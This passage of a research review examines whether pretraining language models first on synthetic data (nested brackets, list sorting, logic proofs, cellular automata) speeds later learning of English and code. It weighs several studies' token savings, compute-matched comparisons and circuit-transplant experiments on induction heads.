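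The exchange rates are also hard to interpret. By this measure, a step of additional English was worth 6.7 ordinary steps of English, which its content cannot explain. Hu and colleagues ran the additional English as a separate phase with its own learning-rate schedule, so restarting the schedule may account for much of this figure and of the one for brackets. The loss was 0.013 lower with crossing brackets than with additional English, but each loss has an uncertainty of about 0.015.

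In the headline result, a billion-parameter model trained first on 30 million tokens of brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match the final loss of a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text, a saving of 33%. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that the final loss in the same experiment fell by only about 0.6%, or 2% in perplexity. Loss falls so slowly late in training that even a small reduction takes a great deal of text, so the gain looks larger when measured in tokens than in loss. Stern and colleagues also cite a replication that recovered the gain under the original conditions but not consistently with other model sizes, tokenizers and languages.

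To test whether the model reuses what it learned from brackets when it learns English, Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the model on English and switched off the other half. The model predicted English much better with the bracket heads than with a random half. This suggests reuse, but bracket training may have made some heads stronger, and strong heads would matter for any later task. The comparison with random heads doesn't rule this out.

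### Different layers for different data

To find which layers carry the benefit of pretraining, Shinnick and colleagues pretrained two-layer transformers on sequences from simple programs and moved either all the weights or only some of them to a new task. On retrieval from a list of 30 pairs, a model pretrained on copying got 18.8% right when it kept all its weights and 99.0% when it kept only the attention layers, so its pretrained feedforward layers interfered with the new task. Starting from random weights gave 11.3%. Pretraining on nested brackets had the opposite result, with 98.3% for all the weights and 11.6% for attention alone. Combining attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates with feedforward layers from one trained on a cellular automaton gave 94.4% on retrieval and 99.4% on sorting.

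The effect on English was much smaller than on those symbolic tasks. On a test of predicting the last token of short passages from children's stories, pretraining on nested brackets raised accuracy from 40.2% to 41.6%, while pretraining on copying lowered it to 37.9%. Accuracy was still 41.1% after the pretrained weights were shuffled within each layer, so about two thirds of the gain seems to come from the scale of the weights.

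*Procedural Pretraining*, by largely the same group, extends this to ordinary language-model training. Its main models have 124 million parameters, and the best synthetic data were lists to sort, deduplicate or merge. The last column gives the share of the original text that a pre-pretrained model needed to match the baseline's loss.

| Text | Tokens in the baseline's training | Synthetic tokens | Text needed |
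| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Python with comments | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| School-style mathematics problems | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

The gains remained at 1.3 billion parameters, where pretraining on 82 million synthetic tokens let the model match the baseline with 66% of 6.6 billion tokens of web text, and with 75% of 10.5 billion tokens of code. With all the training data, perplexity fell from 28.8 to 27.3 on web pages and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. Transferring only the feedforward layers worked best for English, reducing the share of text needed from 55% to 42%. Transferring only the attention layers worked best for code without comments.

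On web pages, each synthetic token replaced about 140 tokens of text, which is a lot for a model to gain from learning on two million tokens of sorted lists. The researchers argue that rescaled weights can't explain their gains, because shuffling the weights removed most of the gains. But they ran that test on small symbolic tasks, not on the large text collections, and in the one language test by Shinnick and colleagues, most of the gain survived shuffling. The web-page baseline also started at its full learning rate, without the usual gradual increase, so a short synthetic phase may have helped by preventing a poor start to training.

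### Logic proofs and longer runs

Bracket and sorting tasks use only a few operations. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used formal proofs instead. They collected 247 inference rules, such as "from P → Q and P, conclude Q", and had a program chain them into proofs. Given the premises, the goal and the steps so far, the model had to write the next step, which requires matching variables across formulas and working out which premises can be combined. A model with 254 million parameters trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs, then on roughly 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

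| First phase | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting, merging and removing duplicates | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logic proofs | 11.074 | 87.4% |

After 100 billion tokens, no kind of pre-pretraining had improved perplexity by as much as 1%. The differences show up in the 17 skills, which include manipulating strings, forming words and reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues report that the model pre-pretrained on logic reached 80% on these skills with 36 billion fewer tokens than the baseline. That saving is hard to interpret because the baseline finished at 77.3%. Either the baseline had passed 80% earlier and slipped back, or the saving is counted only to the end of its run.

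The choice of skills also favors the pre-pretrained models. Cheng and colleagues kept only skills on which at least one of these models reached 80%, which drops any skill that only the baseline mastered. A ten-point lead over the baseline may well be real, but they ran each condition only once, and one run on skills chosen this way can't establish it.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested five kinds of synthetic data on models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, with up to 100 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics. The gains on later benchmarks persisted, and at 3 billion parameters pre-pretraining saved at least 21 billion tokens. But the gains did not consistently come with better grammar judgments. Brackets may therefore help for some reason other than teaching a model how clauses nest,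 the original motivation for using them.

### Matching the computation

A model that trains on brackets and then on the full amount of text has had more training than its baseline, so the practical question is whether the extra computation would have helped more if spent on text. Hu and colleagues and *Procedural Pretraining* had already included the synthetic tokens when calculating their savings. Stern and colleagues fixed the total number of arithmetic operations, gave between 0% and 10% of it to synthetic data, and tuned the settings separately for each share, including model size in most runs. They also varied the initial weights, which earlier studies had kept the same.

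The effect of the symbolic data depended on the model's initial weights. Stern and colleagues repeated an experiment with neural cellular automata, grids of coloured cells that a small random network updates step by step. A model with 400 million parameters, trained on 164 million tokens of these grids and then about 9 billion tokens of web text, reached a perplexity 5.4% lower than the baseline's. When they reduced the standard deviation of the initial token embeddings from 1 to 0.02, the baseline improved by 9.0% and the grids no longer made any difference.

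| Test | Parameters | Text | Effect of synthetic data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic data added on top | 336 million | 50 or 100 million tokens | Brackets and grids both helped |
| Synthetic data added on top | 336 million | 1 billion tokens | No gain with the best initial weights |
| Fixed computation, scarce text | 561–708 million | 100 million tokens, repeated | Worse at every share |
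| Fixed computation, plentiful text | 179–561 million | Up to the budget | No significant gain |
| Fixed computation, long run | 881 million | 50 billion tokens | No gain |

The benefit in the first row is real, because it holds against a baseline with well-chosen initial weights. It disappears by a billion tokens, presumably because the model has by then learned from the text whatever it learned from the brackets. Against a baseline with worse initial weights, the benefit is still there at a billion tokens, which may be why earlier studies kept finding one.

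When the baseline gets the same total computation, even the gain at 100 million tokens disappears, because the baseline can train on the same text more than once. The budget in that test allowed roughly three passes over the text, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work which found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, so the test covers moderate scarcity. With enough computation for dozens of passes, repeating the text would help much less, and synthetic data might then give better results.

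A few benchmark scores did improve. At the smallest budget with plentiful text, giving 1% of the computation to a synthetic retrieval task raised the score on a collection of 22 benchmarks from 0.088 to 0.097, and giving it 5% raised the score to 0.108. But giving 1% to a second collection of ordinary web text raised the score to 0.106, so little of the gain can be attributed to the synthetic content. The researchers also tried only a few shares of computation and couldn't do a full search of settings for their largest runs.

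They also tracked how well the models predicted brackets, grids or code once training on text began. Performance started to fall immediately. Models that instead had the same data mixed into every batch kept improving at predicting it, but the added data did not significantly improve their English.

### The circuit that survives a reset

A model can lose its skill with brackets and still keep parts that help it with English. Fittschen and colleagues looked for such parts in transformers with 127 million parameters. They trained each model on up to 100 million words of English, German, Turkish, part-of-speech tags (each English word replaced by a label such as "noun") or crossing brackets. They then replaced the tokenizer, embeddings and output layer, and trained the models on English text. The table gives perplexity after different amounts of this English training, for models first trained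 on 100 million words.

| First phase | After 10 million words | After 30 million | After 300 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 250.4 | 90.2 | 33.2 |
| English | 137.5 | 70.9 | 32.9 |
| German | 163.4 | 77.9 | not tested |
| Turkish | 157.1 | 78.9 | not tested |
| Part-of-speech tags | 219.4 | 81.1 | not tested |
| Crossing brackets | 242.6 | 82.9 | 32.2 |

Human language gave by far the largest head start, and German and Turkish gave most of the benefit that English did. But the English model's lead shrank from 45% to 1% as the second phase got longer. At 300 million words, the model that began with brackets was slightly ahead, 3% over the baseline. That result comes from a single bracket model, and the four trained on fewer brackets did about as well as the baseline.

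Most of the early lead came from induction heads and the parts that supply them. The models pretrained on English had these heads from the first phase, and the lead closed as the baseline grew its own, after about 15 to 30 million words. The researchers then transplanted parts of the English model into a random one and measured how much of the gain remained after 30 million words:

- The first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads gave 79% of the gain.
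- The first layer and six random heads gave 37%.
- When the researchers did the reverse, and reset the first layer and those six heads in the English model, only 6% of its gain was left.

They also built the circuit by hand, writing it into random weights using a few measurements of how strongly the English model's heads respond to random tokens. The hand-built model reached a perplexity of 70.5, against 70.9 for the English model and 88.4 for plain random weights. The added structure kept the weights at their normal starting scale, so better scaling can't explain the result. This shows, for one small model and one stage of training, that a pretrained model's advantage can consist of one specific operation unrelated to the meaning of words.

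This advantage is short-lived, which may explain why Hu and colleagues found that practice at copying strings did not improve their models' English, even though it should teach induction heads. They measured after 665 million tokens, long after an ordinary model has formed induction heads. The models that had practised copying did beat the baseline on a separate test, in which a passage repeats a list of words.

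### What this implies for symbolic tasks

The hand-built circuit supports the second step of the argument for pretraining, that training on text stores operations in a form that doesn't depend on particular words. But how much brackets help with English doesn't determine how much text helps with symbolic tasks, because the second phase of training can teach more in one direction than in the other. Web text soon teaches a model to match and copy tokens, so a head start in those skills matters little there, whereas ten thousand palindromes with yes/no labels may never teach them. A symbolic task with few examples is closer to the first row of the table from Stern and colleagues, where text was scarce and pre-pretraining helped. Their compute-matched result also matters less to someone who downloads a finished language model, since they don't have to do the pretraining themselves.

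Resetting the embeddings makes the reverse experiment clean, but it also prevents the experiment from detecting transfer through the embeddings, which is where much of GPT-2's advantage on addition lay.

The reverse studies contain one direct comparison between text and synthetic data on a symbolic task. Shinnick and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on either web text or program-generated sequences, then trained it to multiply five-digit numbers. Pretraining on the program-generated sequences worked better than pretraining on text, but only slightly better than starting from random weights, with 46.7% of digits correct against 42.7% and a spread of about five points between runs. In *Procedural Pretraining*, a model of the same size that was first trained to merge lists reached 63.5%.
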